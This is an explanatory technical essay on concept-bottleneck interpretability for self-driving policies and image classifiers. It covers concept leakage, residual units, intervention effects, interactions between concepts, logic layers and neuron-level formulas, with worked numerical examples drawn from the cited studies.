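The grandmasters are among the best players in the world and had time to analyse each position in depth, but in the new puzzles they chose a different move from AlphaZero's more than half the time. The earlier version of the study reports that the grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then decided against it, perhaps because familiar strategies seemed safer. Schut and colleagues call this overthinking.

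A driver has neither the time nor the training to compare the scene with four examples. On the street with the bus, the car is 20 m behind the cyclist and approaches him at 10 m/s. On a dry road (μ = 0.7), the gap shrinks by another 7.3 m under hard braking before the speeds match, so braking must begin within about 1.3 seconds. In that time, the driver would have to read the explanation, decide that the car is making a mistake and press the pedal.

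Examples could still help if people study them before the drive. A manufacturer could show safety drivers recorded scenes in which an unnamed unit was active, give the unit an arbitrary label such as "pattern 7", and let them practise on new scenes. Once they have learned the label, they may understand it as quickly as an ordinary word, but a passenger without this training would not understand it.

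This would work only if the unit responded to one recognisable kind of situation. The unit that highlighted a sign, the signals and the cars ahead would need several unrelated sets of examples, and the driver would not know which one applied. The pattern would also have to stay the same after software updates. If retraining changes the units as much as a new random start changed the clusters in Go, drivers would have to relearn the patterns after every update, and keeping an old label on a new pattern could be worse than having no label.

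A warning that the named concepts do not account for the decision might be more useful to an untrained driver than an explanation of an unnamed unit. The car could recalculate its action with the unnamed units set to their average values. If it brakes but would have held its speed under the recalculation, the display could show "other reason" beside the named concepts. This would not identify the reason, but it would keep the driver from taking a named concept such as "close to cyclist" for the full explanation.

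The average values used in this test may form a combination that never occurs in traffic, so the policy's response to them may be meaningless. Engineers could use values from similar recorded scenes instead. They would also have to measure how often the warning appears. If most decisions depend on the unnamed units, as they might in a policy with 9 concept units and 23 unnamed ones, the warning would be on most of the time and drivers would soon ignore it.

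## Whether concept units mean what their names say

A display that shows "other reason" when unnamed units change the car's action is reliable only if the named units carry no information beyond what their names describe, and they often do. A unit labelled "pedestrian near" can be accurate for every pedestrian and still pass other information to the part of the policy that chooses the action.

### Two signals in one number

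Suppose "pedestrian near" has a value of 0.1 when nobody is near, 0.81 when a pedestrian stands at the kerb and 0.93 when she walks towards the road. A passenger would read both 0.81 and 0.93 as "yes". But f, the part of the policy that chooses the action, receives the exact number and can learn to brake gently at 0.81 and firmly at 0.93. The difference works like a second concept, "pedestrian walking towards the road", which the display never shows.

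*Leakage*, which might explain how CW-Net drove well despite its low concept accuracy, is information that a concept unit carries beyond what its name says. Parisini, Chakraborti and Harbron (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, introduced two scores for it. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) gives the score for concept-task leakage as

CTL = max(0, [I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)] / H(y)),

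where ĉ is the unit's value, c the correct label and y the correct output. I is mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another, and H(y) is the uncertainty about y before anything is known.

Suppose that, in the example, nobody is near in half of the scenes, and the unit outputs 0.81 in a quarter of them and 0.93 in the remaining quarter. The correct actions in these three cases are to hold speed, brake gently and brake firmly, so H(y) is 1.5 bits. The label gives 1 bit of information about the action and the unit gives all 1.5, so the score is 0.5/1.5 ≈ 0.33. The concept predictions are still 100% correct, because any value above 0.5 counts as "yes".

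The other score, interconcept leakage, measures how much more information two units share than their labels do. It would rise if the "pedestrian near" unit also varied with whether the bus was signalling.

### Why training encourages leakage

Grupen and others train concept-based policies with the joint loss L_RL + λL_C, where L_C is the logarithmic concept loss. If the correct label is 1, L_C is −ln 0.93 ≈ 0.07 when the concept unit outputs 0.93 and −ln 0.81 ≈ 0.21 when it outputs 0.81. Using the lower output to signal gentle braking therefore adds 0.14λ to the joint loss. Training favours the signal if it reduces L_RL by more than 0.14λ.

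A larger λ narrows the gap between the two values but may not close it. Values of 0.98 and 0.995 differ by only 0.015λ in concept loss, and f can use larger weights to amplify the gap between them.

LICORICE removes this incentive by freezing the concept predictor before it trains f, but leakage can still occur. A predictor trained only on labels may be less certain about a distant pedestrian, and f can then use that uncertainty as a rough measure of distance.

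### The argument that there was never a bottleneck

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) argue in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* that the usual training objective requires each unit to contain enough information to predict its concept but doesn't prevent it from containing other information. In the worst case, a single unit could encode the entire image and still predict its concept perfectly. The action would still depend only on the concept units, as π(s) = f(g(s)) requires, but f could receive any information in the image.

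Leakage also makes it unclear how to intervene. An engineer who wants to set "pedestrian near" to "yes" has to choose a number. Koh and colleagues used the 95th percentile of a unit's values for "yes" and the 5th for "no". If the 95th percentile for "pedestrian near" is 0.93, setting the unit to that value also signals that the pedestrian is walking towards the road, and the car brakes firmly.

Almudévar and colleagues propose the *minimal concept bottleneck model* (MCBM). For each training example, it maximises

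log q(y | z) + β Σⱼ log q(cⱼ | zⱼ) − γ Σⱼ KL( p(zⱼ | x) ‖ q(zⱼ | cⱼ) ),

where x is the input, zⱼ the value of unit j, z all the units together, cⱼ the correct concept label and y the correct answer.

- log q(y | z) increases when the units lead to the correct answer. An ordinary network trains on this term alone.
- β Σⱼ log q(cⱼ | zⱼ) increases when each concept can be predicted from its own unit. With this term added, the network is an ordinary concept bottleneck.
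- γ Σⱼ KL(…) is the *information bottleneck*. It penalises the difference between a unit's distribution given the image and its distribution given only the label. If the penalty is zero, the image reveals nothing about the unit that the label does not.

Both distributions are normal with a standard deviation of 1, so the penalty for a unit is half the squared distance between their centres. For a yes-or-no concept, the label's distribution is centred on 3 for "yes" and −3 for "no".

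The probabilities 0.81 and 0.93 correspond to raw unit values of 1.45 and 2.59. The penalties on these raw values are about 1.2 and 0.09, so training moves both towards 3. Training also adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to every unit, which makes small differences nearly useless. If the two kinds of scene ended up at 2.9 and 3.1, f could distinguish them correctly only 54% of the time. An engineer intervenes by setting a unit to 3 or −3.

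### What the penalty removed and what it cost

Almudévar and colleagues tested the method on five image datasets. They left some properties out of each vocabulary and trained separate networks to predict these properties from the concept units. The table compares leakage in an ordinary bottleneck and an MCBM trained with the largest γ, for omitted properties related to the answer. Leakage is the share of uncertainty about these properties that the units removed, beyond what the correct concepts revealed.

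| Images | Leakage, ordinary | Leakage, MCBM | Task accuracy, ordinary | Task accuracy, MCBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D (simple objects) | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D (simple shapes) | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 (ten classes of object) | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| CUB (birds) | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| AwA2 (animals) | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

On MPI3D and Shapes3D, every model predicted all the concepts correctly, so perfect concept accuracy does not rule out leakage. In Shapes3D, the ordinary bottleneck removed 20.6% of the uncertainty about orientation, although orientation was irrelevant to the answer. Networks can keep information irrelevant to the task if training does not penalise it.

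The large drops in accuracy show that the named concepts contributed little on these two sets. Almudévar and colleagues do not consider the drops a flaw, because the predictions rely less on unnamed information. But a similar drop could make a driving policy unusable.

Even slight leakage can have a large effect on the output, so a leakage score close to zero does not show that the effect is small. With the smallest γ, Shapes3D still had 2.5% leakage and 100% accuracy. With the middle setting, leakage fell to 0.2% and accuracy to 32.2%.

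The penalty barely reduced leakage on CIFAR-10. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that leakage is difficult to remove completely when images vary a lot, and street scenes vary far more than Shapes3D. Developers also have to choose γ without being able to directly measure leakage of unlabelled properties, although Almudévar and colleagues suggest some indirect measures.

Correcting concepts worked best in MCBMs with a small or medium γ. In ordinary bottlenecks, correcting several concepts sometimes increased the error. The methods performed almost equally on AwA2, where leakage was already low.

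### Correcting a concept but not the residual

Unnamed units can hold information that the named concepts leave out, which reduces the need to encode it in the named units. But when an engineer corrects a named concept, the unnamed units do not change, and they may still contain evidence for the old value.

Suppose the car's braking strength, from 0 to 1, is

w × c + (1 − w) × r,

where c is "pedestrian near", r is a residual unit and w is a weight between 0 and 1. If c and r are always equal during training, every w leads to the same braking, so the reward doesn't determine which w the policy learns. Let w be 0.2. Low sun then hides a pedestrian from the camera, and both units are 0. The engineer sets c to 1, but braking strength rises only to 0.2 because r still represents a clear road. Zabounidis and colleagues, who found that correcting named concepts did not help their soft policy in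 the game of tag, point out that errors in the residual remain after an intervention.

Correcting a concept can also make the action worse. Suppose another policy brakes with strength c + r, where c is its pedestrian concept and r is a learned term. The policy mistakes a poster of a person for a pedestrian, so c is 1. If training has made r equal −1 for posters, the errors cancel and the car does not brake. When the engineer corrects c to 0, the sum becomes −1 and the car might accelerate.

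### Can leakage be harmless?

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is benign, and necessary when a vocabulary is incomplete. For leakage to be benign, the extra information must cover what the concepts lack, and the information about each concept must stay in the part that an intervention overwrites. Training with an *intervention loss* encourages this by penalizing the error in the answer after every concept has been set to its correct value.

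On bird images with only 22 concepts, a bottleneck with little leakage was 47.6% accurate, while a model with 500 extra unnamed units and the intervention loss reached 73.3%. The larger model also responded well to corrections. About 4.3 of the five concepts it weighted most heavily for each species were the same as in the low-leakage bottleneck, compared with 2.0 without the intervention loss. The named concepts evidently still mattered, even with more than 20 times as many unnamed units.

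But the intervention loss only measures performance when all concepts are correct, and a person will usually correct just a few. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, prove that correcting only some concepts can do arbitrarily large harm, even when one of the two conditions for benign leakage holds exactly and the other holds as closely as desired.

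They also trained models on bird images with sets of 50 concepts and corrected the concepts in 512 random orders. With the intervention loss, the error rose above its uncorrected level at some point in 91.2% of these orders. Adding a penalty for each correction that increases the error reduced this to 51.4%.

Most of these increases were tiny. The largest increase in the loss averaged 0.0054 with the intervention loss alone and 0.0004 with both penalties. Accuracy before any corrections stayed at about 78%. Harm was more common when the concepts explained less of the answer. This is a concern for driving, where some important quantities have no names.

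### Updating the residual along with the concept

Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, try to update the old evidence as well. For each image, their model, Res-SCBM, predicts an expected value for every named and unnamed unit and a covariance matrix, which describes how the units vary together around those values. If an engineer changes the named units from their expected values μ_c to z_c, the expected values of the residual units become

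μ_r + Σ_rc Σ_cc⁻¹ (z_c − μ_c),

where Σ_rc contains the covariances between residual and named units and Σ_cc those among the named units. Statisticians call this step Gaussian conditioning.

With one named unit and one residual unit, each with a variance of 1, and a correlation of 0.8 between them, the formula for the residual's expected value simplifies to μ_r + 0.8(z_c − μ_c). Raising the concept by 1 therefore raises the residual's expected value by 0.8. Correcting the concept also reduces the residual's variance from 1 to 1 − 0.8² = 0.36.

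In the low-sun example, changing the probability of "pedestrian near" from 0.1 to 0.9 raises its value before conversion to a probability from −2.2 to 2.2. A residual unit then rises by 3.5, from −2 to 1.5, which raises its own probability from 0.12 to 0.82. The residual unit would not move if the correlation were 0, and it would duplicate the concept if the correlation were 1.

The correlation has to exist within a single image. If both units are high in every scene with a pedestrian and low in all others, the model can express this through their expected values alone. The covariance for each image can then be close to zero, and if it is, a correction barely changes the residual. Marcou and colleagues list this among the method's limitations.

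They tested Res-SCBM with 20 residual units on birds and animals, using deliberately incomplete vocabularies. The table shows task accuracy before any corrections.

| Model | Birds, 22 concepts | Animals, 9 concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Hard concepts only | 47.9% | 68.2% |
| Concepts with covariance, no residual | 49.0% | 68.4% |
| Res-SCBM | 68.2% | 91.8% |
| Ordinary network | 64.8% | 92.5% |
| Linear classifier with correct concepts | 84.9% | 76.2% |

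With all the bird concepts corrected, Res-SCBM exceeded 90%, more than the correct concepts achieved alone. The residual therefore added useful information without making corrections ineffective.

How much the covariance contributed is less clear, because Res-SCBM also trains with an intervention loss. Without that loss, a version with 500 residual units hardly responded to corrections, even though it still updated those units through the covariance. With the loss, versions with 20 and 500 units responded about equally well. Espinosa Zarlenga's model with 500 unnamed units also responded, and it had no covariance, so the intervention loss may account for most of the benefit. Testing a version with the loss but without the covariance update would help settle this. The covariance matrix is also large, with 136,503 distinct variances and covariances for 22 concepts and 500 residual units.

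Engineers can add a covariance to a finished model. Hoffmann, Laguna and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, did this in about 12 minutes on the bird images, while training a similar model from scratch took more than two hours. Switching the addition off restores the original predictions, which could help a manufacturer whose policy has already passed safety tests. Their covariance links only named concepts to each other, so it doesn't update a residual.

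### From image classification to driving

The results for MCBMs, Res-SCBM and the intervention losses come from image classification, apart from some synthetic data that Verghese and colleagues used. None of this work shows that the methods make concept units more trustworthy in policies trained by reward. The evidence for such policies is narrower. Raman and colleagues, for example, showed that correcting concepts can raise the reward in games, but that result does not measure leakage. In *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models*, Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues (2023) mention earlier work in which reducing leakage between the concepts of reinforcement learning agents increased the agents' reward, but their own experiments are on image classification.

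The intervention loss does not transfer directly to reinforcement learning because it needs a correct answer for every image, and a street scene has no labelled correct action. Developers could instead let the policy drive with correct concept values and train it on the resulting reward, but they would need a simulator that supplies those values.

A harmful correction can also do more damage in driving than in bird classification, because braking too late changes every later frame, while a classifier's answer for one bird doesn't affect the next photograph.

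### Tests to ask for

A concept-based explanation of a driving policy is easier to trust if the developer has overwritten every concept, alone and in realistic combinations, and recorded how the action and later reward changed. Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues also replace an image's concept values with those of another image chosen at random. If performance hardly drops, the network makes little use of its concepts.

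The developer should also remove or shuffle the residual. In *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, Debot and Marra (2025) define the Sidechannel Independence Score as the share of outputs that stay the same when the residual no longer depends on the input. A high score can mislead in driving. Suppose a car holds its speed in 95% of frames and brakes in the rest, but would hold its speed in all of them without the residual. The score is 95%, although every decision to brake depends on the residual. The developer should therefore report the score separately for braking and other rare actions.

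A drop in accuracy after shuffling isn't necessarily a fault, because the concepts may be too broad to determine the class. Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues use 100 image classes in 20 groups of five, with the group as the concept. Even a perfect concept prediction leaves five possible classes, so accuracy without the residual cannot exceed 20% if the classes are equally common. The drop shows how much of the decision the named concepts leave unexplained.

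The developer can also train a separate network to predict the action from the residual alone. Its accuracy should be compared with that of always guessing the most common action and that of predicting from the concepts alone. Debot and Marra describe an extreme case in which a single unnamed unit contains the whole answer. If the residual predicts braking almost perfectly, the policy may not need its concepts, but only the shuffling test can show whether the policy uses the residual.

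The developer can look for leakage in a policy without a residual by comparing that policy with the best one that receives correct concept values. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines leakage in classifiers as accuracy above the highest achievable with correct concepts. Comparing rewards in the same way is harder because nobody knows the best possible driving policy.

A single leakage score is not enough to show that concept units mean what their names say. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), the model with the lowest concept-task leakage of the four models (0.0017) had such a low score only because it predicted the answer from the image instead of from its concepts.

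A policy can pass all of these tests and still have a wrongly named unit. Suppose every nearby pedestrian in the training data stood at a zebra crossing, and every crossing had a pedestrian. A unit named "pedestrian nearby" could then detect crossings instead and still match the labels perfectly. It would have no leakage, overwriting it would change the braking, and the policy might need no residual. Engineers would have to show the policy a pedestrian away from a crossing, or a crossing with nobody near it, to find the mistake.

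## Discovering interactions between concepts

An explanation can misstate why a car braked even when every concept unit matches its name exactly. A stopped bus and a pedestrian at the kerb may each be only a weak reason to brake, but together they are a strong reason, because the pedestrian may be about to cross in front of the bus. A display that gives each concept its own weight cannot show this combined effect.

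### The effect of two concepts together

Suppose an engineer overwrites these two concepts with every combination of values, holds the others fixed and records the probability that the policy brakes. The numbers in this example are invented.

| | No pedestrian at kerb | Pedestrian at kerb |
|---|---|---|
| Bus not stopped | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Bus stopped | 0.10 | 0.80 |

Let f(1, 0) be the probability with the bus concept on and the pedestrian concept off, and so on. The *interaction* between the two concepts is

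f(1, 1) − f(1, 0) − f(0, 1) + f(0, 0) = 0.80 − 0.10 − 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.60.

The bus alone adds 0.05 to the probability, and the pedestrian alone adds 0.10. If the effects added up, the probability with both would be 0.20, but the actual value is 0.60 higher.

A linear layer computes w₀ + w₁b + w₂p, where b and p are the two concept values. All three weights cancel in the interaction formula, so the interaction is zero whatever the network learns. If the four cases are equally common, the least-squares fit to the table is 0.65 with both concepts, 0.25 with the bus alone, 0.30 with the pedestrian alone and −0.10 with neither. This fit underestimates braking in the dangerous case, where both concepts are present, and gives a negative probability when neither is.

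Many networks avoid impossible probabilities by treating the linear sum as log-odds, ln(P/(1 − P)). Effects that add up on that scale do not add up as probabilities. In the example, adding the two separate effects in log-odds gives a braking probability of 0.27 when both concepts are present. That result has an interaction of 0.07 in probability but zero in log-odds. The policy's actual probability of 0.80 requires an interaction in log-odds too, of 2.37. Reports of an interaction must therefore state the scale.

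With one extra input, the product bp, which is 1 only when both concepts are 1, the linear layer can reproduce the table exactly as 0.05 + 0.05b + 0.10p + 0.60bp. But someone has to know which product to add, just as people had to write the relation functions for SCoBots by hand. A neural network in place of the linear layer can learn the product without being given it, but people can't then read the product off the network's weights.

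### Going together and acting together

Two concepts can be correlated on the road without interacting in the policy. Buses stop where people wait, so "bus stopped" and "pedestrian at kerb" are correlated even if the policy ignores both. Concepts that are statistically independent on the road can still interact strongly in the policy.

Correlation also makes interactions harder to measure from recordings. Suppose 1,000 frames include only 20 with a stopped bus and no pedestrian. If the true probability of braking in those frames is 0.10, the car brakes in two of them on average, but zero or four would not be unusual. Those frames may also differ from the rest in traffic or speed. Overwriting the concepts in a bottleneck avoids both problems, although it can create combinations that never occur on a street.

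Several methods that claim to model relations between concepts mainly learn which concepts are associated. *A survey on Concept-based Approaches For Model Improvement* (2024) describes older concept graphs whose links come from shared information or from image parts that are active at the same time. *Graph Concept Bottleneck Models* (Xu, Weng and colleagues, 2025) instead learns the links during training. Its model uses one table of link strengths for all images and mixes each concept's value with the values of linked concepts before classifying the image.

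The graph improved accuracy on every image set in the main comparison, though by very different amounts. Adding it to one existing method raised accuracy from 74.7% to 78.0% on birds, from 79.0% to 89.3% on flowers and from 95.7% to 96.0% on CIFAR-10. In a model trained with concept labels, it raised bird accuracy from 78.5% to 80.0% but made the concept predictions slightly worse.

Xu and colleagues also replaced the learned graph with 50 pairs of related concepts that ChatGPT had listed. Accuracy on birds was 77.7% with this list and 77.1% with the learned graph. ChatGPT had no information about the classifier, so a graph can help without describing how the classifier makes its predictions. One learned link that they call non-obvious joins "a loud, harsh cry" to "a raucous call", although both phrases describe sounds, which photographs don't record.

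When concept values are mixed, correcting one concept also changes its neighbours, which made corrections more effective in tests. But if an engineer sets "bus stopped" to 1 and the model raises "pedestrian at kerb" in response, the four values in the braking table no longer isolate the effects of the two concepts.

CREAM, the model in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, uses a graph to control how information flows from one concept to another and from concepts to the answer. A designer can draw this graph, or a program can discover it. Its links come closer to describing influence, but they do not show how large an effect is or whether it depends on a second concept.

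### Logic gates between the concepts and the answer

Vemuri, Bellamkonda and colleagues (2025), in *LogicCBMs*, insert a layer of logical operations between the concepts and a linear classifier. Each unit in this layer receives two concept values, A and B, between 0 and 1. It computes sixteen operations on them, written as ordinary arithmetic so that training can adjust the network. The coefficient of AB in each operation is exactly its interaction:

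| Operation | Arithmetic form | Interaction |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | 0 |
| A and B | AB | +1 |
| A or B | A + B − AB | −1 |
| either A or B, but not both | A + B − 2AB | −2 |
| if A, then B | 1 − A + AB | +1 |

Each unit learns a weight for each operation and outputs the largest weighted result. The table gives classification accuracy on three image datasets. All the models are concept bottlenecks, but they differ in what follows the concepts.

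| After the concepts | Birds | Animals | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear layer | 75.2% | 88.8% | 55.4% |
| Small neural network | 72.6% | 89.2% | 65.0% |
| Logic layer, 16 operations | 81.1% | 90.0% | 68.5% |
| Logic layer, 8 operations | 63.3% | 86.4% | 59.5% |

The logic layer was best on all three, but the results do not show that it found the right interactions. A small neural network can also express interactions, yet it did worse than the linear layer on birds. Vemuri and colleagues also found that random pairs of concepts worked as well as learned pairs, so they used random ones. The bird model's 312 concepts form 48,516 pairs, and its 250 units cover about 0.5% of them. If such a small random sample is enough, many different sets of formulas must support the same accuracy, so a pair's presence in the model is little evidence that the two concepts belong together.

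The method recovers known rules in small artificial problems. In one, the classes were logical combinations of simple shapes, such as "a sphere or a cone, but not both", and the model learned the correct rules without classification errors. Stacking logic layers to combine more concepts lowered accuracy on real images. On birds, accuracy fell from 81.6% with one layer to 77.6% with two and 58.8% with three. The layers also became narrower, so depth may not be the only cause. These experiments all involve classification rather than training a policy.

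### Formulas for the neurons of a policy

A policy without a bottleneck may combine concepts anywhere in its internal layers. Jiang, Huang and Zuo (2025), in *Compositional Concept-Based Neuron-Level Interpretability for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, search for such combinations one neuron at a time. They studied policies for Blackjack and for LunarLander, a game in which a spacecraft must land upright on a pad. The networks have three layers of 64 neurons, and the formulas describe the second layer. The method has four steps:

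1. It cuts each state variable, such as height or tilt, into intervals. "Height between 0.5 and 0.7" is then a yes-or-no concept.
2. It runs the network on 10,000 states and counts a neuron as active wherever its value is above zero.
3. It builds formulas from the concepts with "and", "or" and "not". This is a *beam search*, which keeps only the ten best formulas from each round and joins those to make longer ones, up to five concepts.
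4. It scores each formula by its *Jaccard similarity* to the neuron, which is the number of states where the neuron is active and the formula true, divided by the number where at least one of these holds.

Jiang and colleagues designed these concepts by hand and leave automatic methods to future work. One such method could use the agent's value function, which estimates future reward, and place a cut where the values on each side vary least. Suppose four states at heights 0.2, 0.4, 1.0 and 1.2 have values of 90, 86, 40 and 44. A cut between 0.4 and 1.0 reduces the average variance within the groups from 533 to 4, while a cut between 0.2 and 0.4 reduces it only to 325.

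This would improve on arbitrary thresholds because the cuts would fall where something important to the agent changes. However, a change in value does not always mean a change in the best action. Cutting one variable at a time can also miss the thresholds that matter for an interaction. Suppose a state has a value of 80 when the spacecraft's tilt counteracts its drift and 20 when the tilt adds to it. If all four combinations of left and right are equally common, the average value is 50 for either direction of tilt and either direction of drift. Cutting at zero tilt or zero drift alone then leaves the variance in value at 900, although the two directions together determine the value completely.

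The beam search can similarly miss interactions because it builds longer formulas only from the ten it has kept. It finds "either A or B, but not both" only if suitable parts, such as "A and not B" and "B and not A", score well enough on their own to be kept.

Many of the resulting formulas are easy to understand. In LunarLander, one neuron matches "left leg or right leg on the ground". Others combine speed with position, or tilt with ground contact. In Blackjack, one neuron matches a hand of 17 to 21 and raises the value of sticking more than that of taking another card. Jiang and colleagues found similar structures in a LunarLander policy that used continuous engine thrust and was trained with a different algorithm.

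### Testing the formulas

A high Jaccard score is weak evidence that a formula describes a neuron when the neuron is almost always active and the formula is almost always true. If a neuron is active in 95% of states and an unrelated formula is true in 95%, chance overlap alone gives a score of about 0.90. If each holds in only 5% of states, the chance score is 0.03. Jiang and colleagues exclude neurons that are active in 5% of states or fewer but set no upper limit.

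The last column below gives a rough comparison for Blackjack, based on card probabilities. It shows the score that a neuron active in every state would get with each formula on newly dealt hands. The experiment's states also include hands after further cards are drawn, so the true values will differ somewhat.

| Neuron | Formula | Reported score | Score if always active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | player has 17 to 21 | 0.92 | 0.35 |
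| 13 | player has 6 to 10 | 0.79 | 0.15 |
| 17 | dealer shows 7 to 10 | 0.89 | 0.54 |
| 6 | player does not have 9, 10 or 11 | 0.89 | 0.88 |

The first three formulas describe something specific about their neurons. Neuron 6 has the same score as neuron 17, but its score is about what a neuron that never switched off would get. Neuron 41 in LunarLander also has a broad formula, which combines being nearly upright with having the left leg off the ground. Both conditions probably hold for most of a normal descent.

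Jiang and colleagues also changed individual states to check whether the neurons and actions responded as the formulas predict. In Blackjack, with the dealer showing 9, they changed the player's hand from 6 to 17. Neuron 13 switched off, as its formula predicts, and the policy changed from taking a card to sticking. But any sensible player would make the same change, and 17 also falls in the range that activates neuron 28, which favours sticking. The test therefore doesn't show that neuron 13 caused the change in action. Setting neuron 13 to zero while leaving the hand at 6 would test its effect directly.

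In LunarLander, they tested neuron 5, which has this formula:

The condition holds in two cases. In the first, the system is not slightly left of centre, is not tilted far to one side, and is either drifting slowly or well right of centre. In the second, it is tilted far to the other side.

In the published check, moving the spacecraft from a horizontal position of 0.27 to −0.24 reduced the neuron's value from 4.00 to −4.48, and the policy fired the main engine instead of the left one. This fits the formula, in which "slightly left of centre" means −0.25 to 0, but it also fits a neuron that simply responds to being on the right. A test at −0.30, just outside that interval, would distinguish the two explanations, because the formula predicts that the neuron becomes active again there, whereas a neuron that responds to being on the right would stay inactive.

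All the networks in these experiments have 64 neurons per layer, and the states contain only a few numbers. The results therefore do not show whether formulas would match neurons as well in a larger network that receives camera images.

### When the rest of the scene changes the interaction

The interaction of 0.60 applies to one particular set of values for the other four street concepts. If the car were already driving slowly, the braking probability with both concepts present might be 0.30 instead of 0.80. The interaction would then shrink to 0.10, provided the other three probabilities stayed the same. Four yes-or-no concepts have 16 possible combinations of values, and the interaction can differ in each.

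Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks*, measure how interactions depend on context. For two inputs i and j, such as two patches of an image, and a set S of other inputs that remain visible, they calculate

v(S with i and j) − v(S with i) − v(S with j) + v(S),

where v is the network's output and a baseline value, typically the average, replaces every hidden input. These are the same four terms as in the braking example. The *order* of the interaction is the number of inputs in S, so an interaction of order 10 still concerns one pair, with ten other inputs visible.

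In networks for images, text, 3D point clouds and tables, pairs of inputs interacted strongly when almost none or almost all of the other inputs were visible, and much more weakly when about half were. This pattern appeared early in training and persisted.

Deng and colleagues explain this by the number of possible contexts. With 12 inputs, a pair has one context of size 0, one of size 10 and 252 of size 5. The training signals from so many different contexts tend to cancel out. Their theorem assumes that these signals average to zero and makes the strength of learning at order m proportional to

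(n − m − 1) / √(number of contexts of size m),

where n is the number of inputs. For n = 12, this gives 11 at order 0, 0.38 at order 5 and 1 at order 10. To match the measured curves, they had to use a much smaller n than the real number of inputs, on the grounds that networks compress redundant inputs.

On a street, a middle-order interaction would depend on some of the other road users but not nearly all of them, as seems common in ordinary traffic. Whether driving policies neglect such interactions is unknown, because the study covers neither policies nor named concepts. Weak middle-order interactions are also not necessarily a fault. When Deng and colleagues trained networks to emphasise them, the networks' performance fell between that of networks emphasising low orders, which generalised better to new data, and networks emphasising high orders, which fitted their training data better.

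### The cost of the search

The 660 statements about twelve road users form 660 × 659 / 2 = 217,470 pairs and about 47.7 million triples. To measure every pairwise interaction in one scene and one context, an engineer would need 218,131 policy outputs: one with all statements off, one with each statement on alone, and one with each pair on. At a millisecond per output, this would take 3.6 minutes per scene and 61 hours for 1,000 scenes. Adding the triples would take another 13 hours per scene.

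When interactions are estimated from recordings, chance is a bigger problem than computing time. Even if no pair interacted, testing every pair at a 5% false-positive rate would still produce about 10,900 apparent interactions. Combinations can also be rare. If two unrelated statements are each true in 1% of frames, both are true in about one frame in 10,000, or once every 17 minutes on average at ten frames a second.

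A beam search that adds one statement at a time takes less computation because it extends only a few formulas. If it keeps ten formulas at each step and can join each one to any of 660 statements or their negations with "and" or "or", it scores 26,400 formulas for each concept it adds. But it discards any combination whose shorter parts score badly, so it can miss three concepts that matter only together. Random pairing, as in LogicCBM, takes even less computation, but 250 random pairs have only about a 0.1% chance of including a particular pair, such as the one for the bus and the pedestrian. An image classifier can use other pairs to make up for a missing one, but an engineer who wants to know about that particular danger needs that pair.

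The meaning of the concepts rules out some pairs in advance. *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Uyterlinde, Mishra and Mettes, 2026) arranges image concepts in a hierarchy, so switching off "animal" also switches off "dog". A dog that is not an animal cannot occur, so one of the four cases needed to measure an interaction is missing. The same applies to "bus ahead" and "vehicle ahead". An engineer could also limit the search to road users who are close to each other, at the risk of missing a fast car that is still far away.

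### Whether a person can read the result

A formula made of readable concepts can still be hard to read. The formula for one Blackjack neuron is "no ace and 20 or 21 and dealer shows 10", without brackets. Jiang and colleagues describe it as a hand of 20 or 21 without an ace against a dealer's ten. Under the usual convention that "and" is applied before "or", it would also be true for a 20 without an ace against a dealer's 6. Brackets would remove the ambiguity, but they would not make the five-concept formula for neuron 5 in LunarLander much easier to apply. Formulas of that length for a layer of 64 neurons could contain 320 mentions of concepts, and the reader would still need the weights to work out the action.

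Shorter formulas can be misleading too. Vemuri and colleagues present "A xor B xor C" as more concise than the equivalent list of cases with "and", "or" and "not". The formula is true when exactly one of the three is true or when all three are, but many readers would overlook the second case. One of their bird formulas is the implication "if the wing is spotted, the upper parts are black", which also holds for every bird without spotted wings, because an implication is true whenever its first part is false.

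A unit in their logic layer can stand for different formulas on different images, because it outputs the largest weighted result each time. If it gives "A and B" a weight of 0.6 and "not A" a weight of 0.4, it acts as "A and B" when both concepts are true and as "not A" when A is false. Reading only the operation with the largest weight therefore gives an incomplete description.

Jiang and colleagues did not test their formulas on human readers. Researchers could usefully do so by giving people a formula and a set of new states, asking them to predict whether the neuron is active, and recording their accuracy and response time. For a driver, the combination would have to fit into a phrase such as "braking because someone may step out in front of the bus". An engineer with a recording could work with a longer formula and check it by changing one part at a time.

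### What combining concepts cannot add

Interactions between concepts cannot recover a distinction that is absent from every concept. If two states have the same concept values, g(s) = g(s′), then h(g(s)) = h(g(s′)) for every function h, including formulas of any length. The six street concepts have the same values for a cyclist at 24 m and one at 12 m, so every combination of those concepts does too. Searching for interactions therefore leaves the abstraction error unchanged.

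Logic layers do not get around this, because the formula that a person reads is the same for both scenes. Their inputs are not strictly 0 or 1, so the exact values may differ between the scenes, but only through leakage.

To recover a missing distinction, a method needs information that the concept values don't contain. *Hierarchical Concept-Based Interpretable Models* (Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) finds it in image models that represent each concept by a list of numbers instead of a single value. The method collects these lists from images where a concept such as "contains vegetables" is present and trains a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that reconstructs each list from a few active features. Each feature becomes a candidate sub-concept, which a person can name by looking at the images that activate it most. This can split "contains vegetables" into "contains onions" and "contains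 carrots", even though neither is in the training labels.

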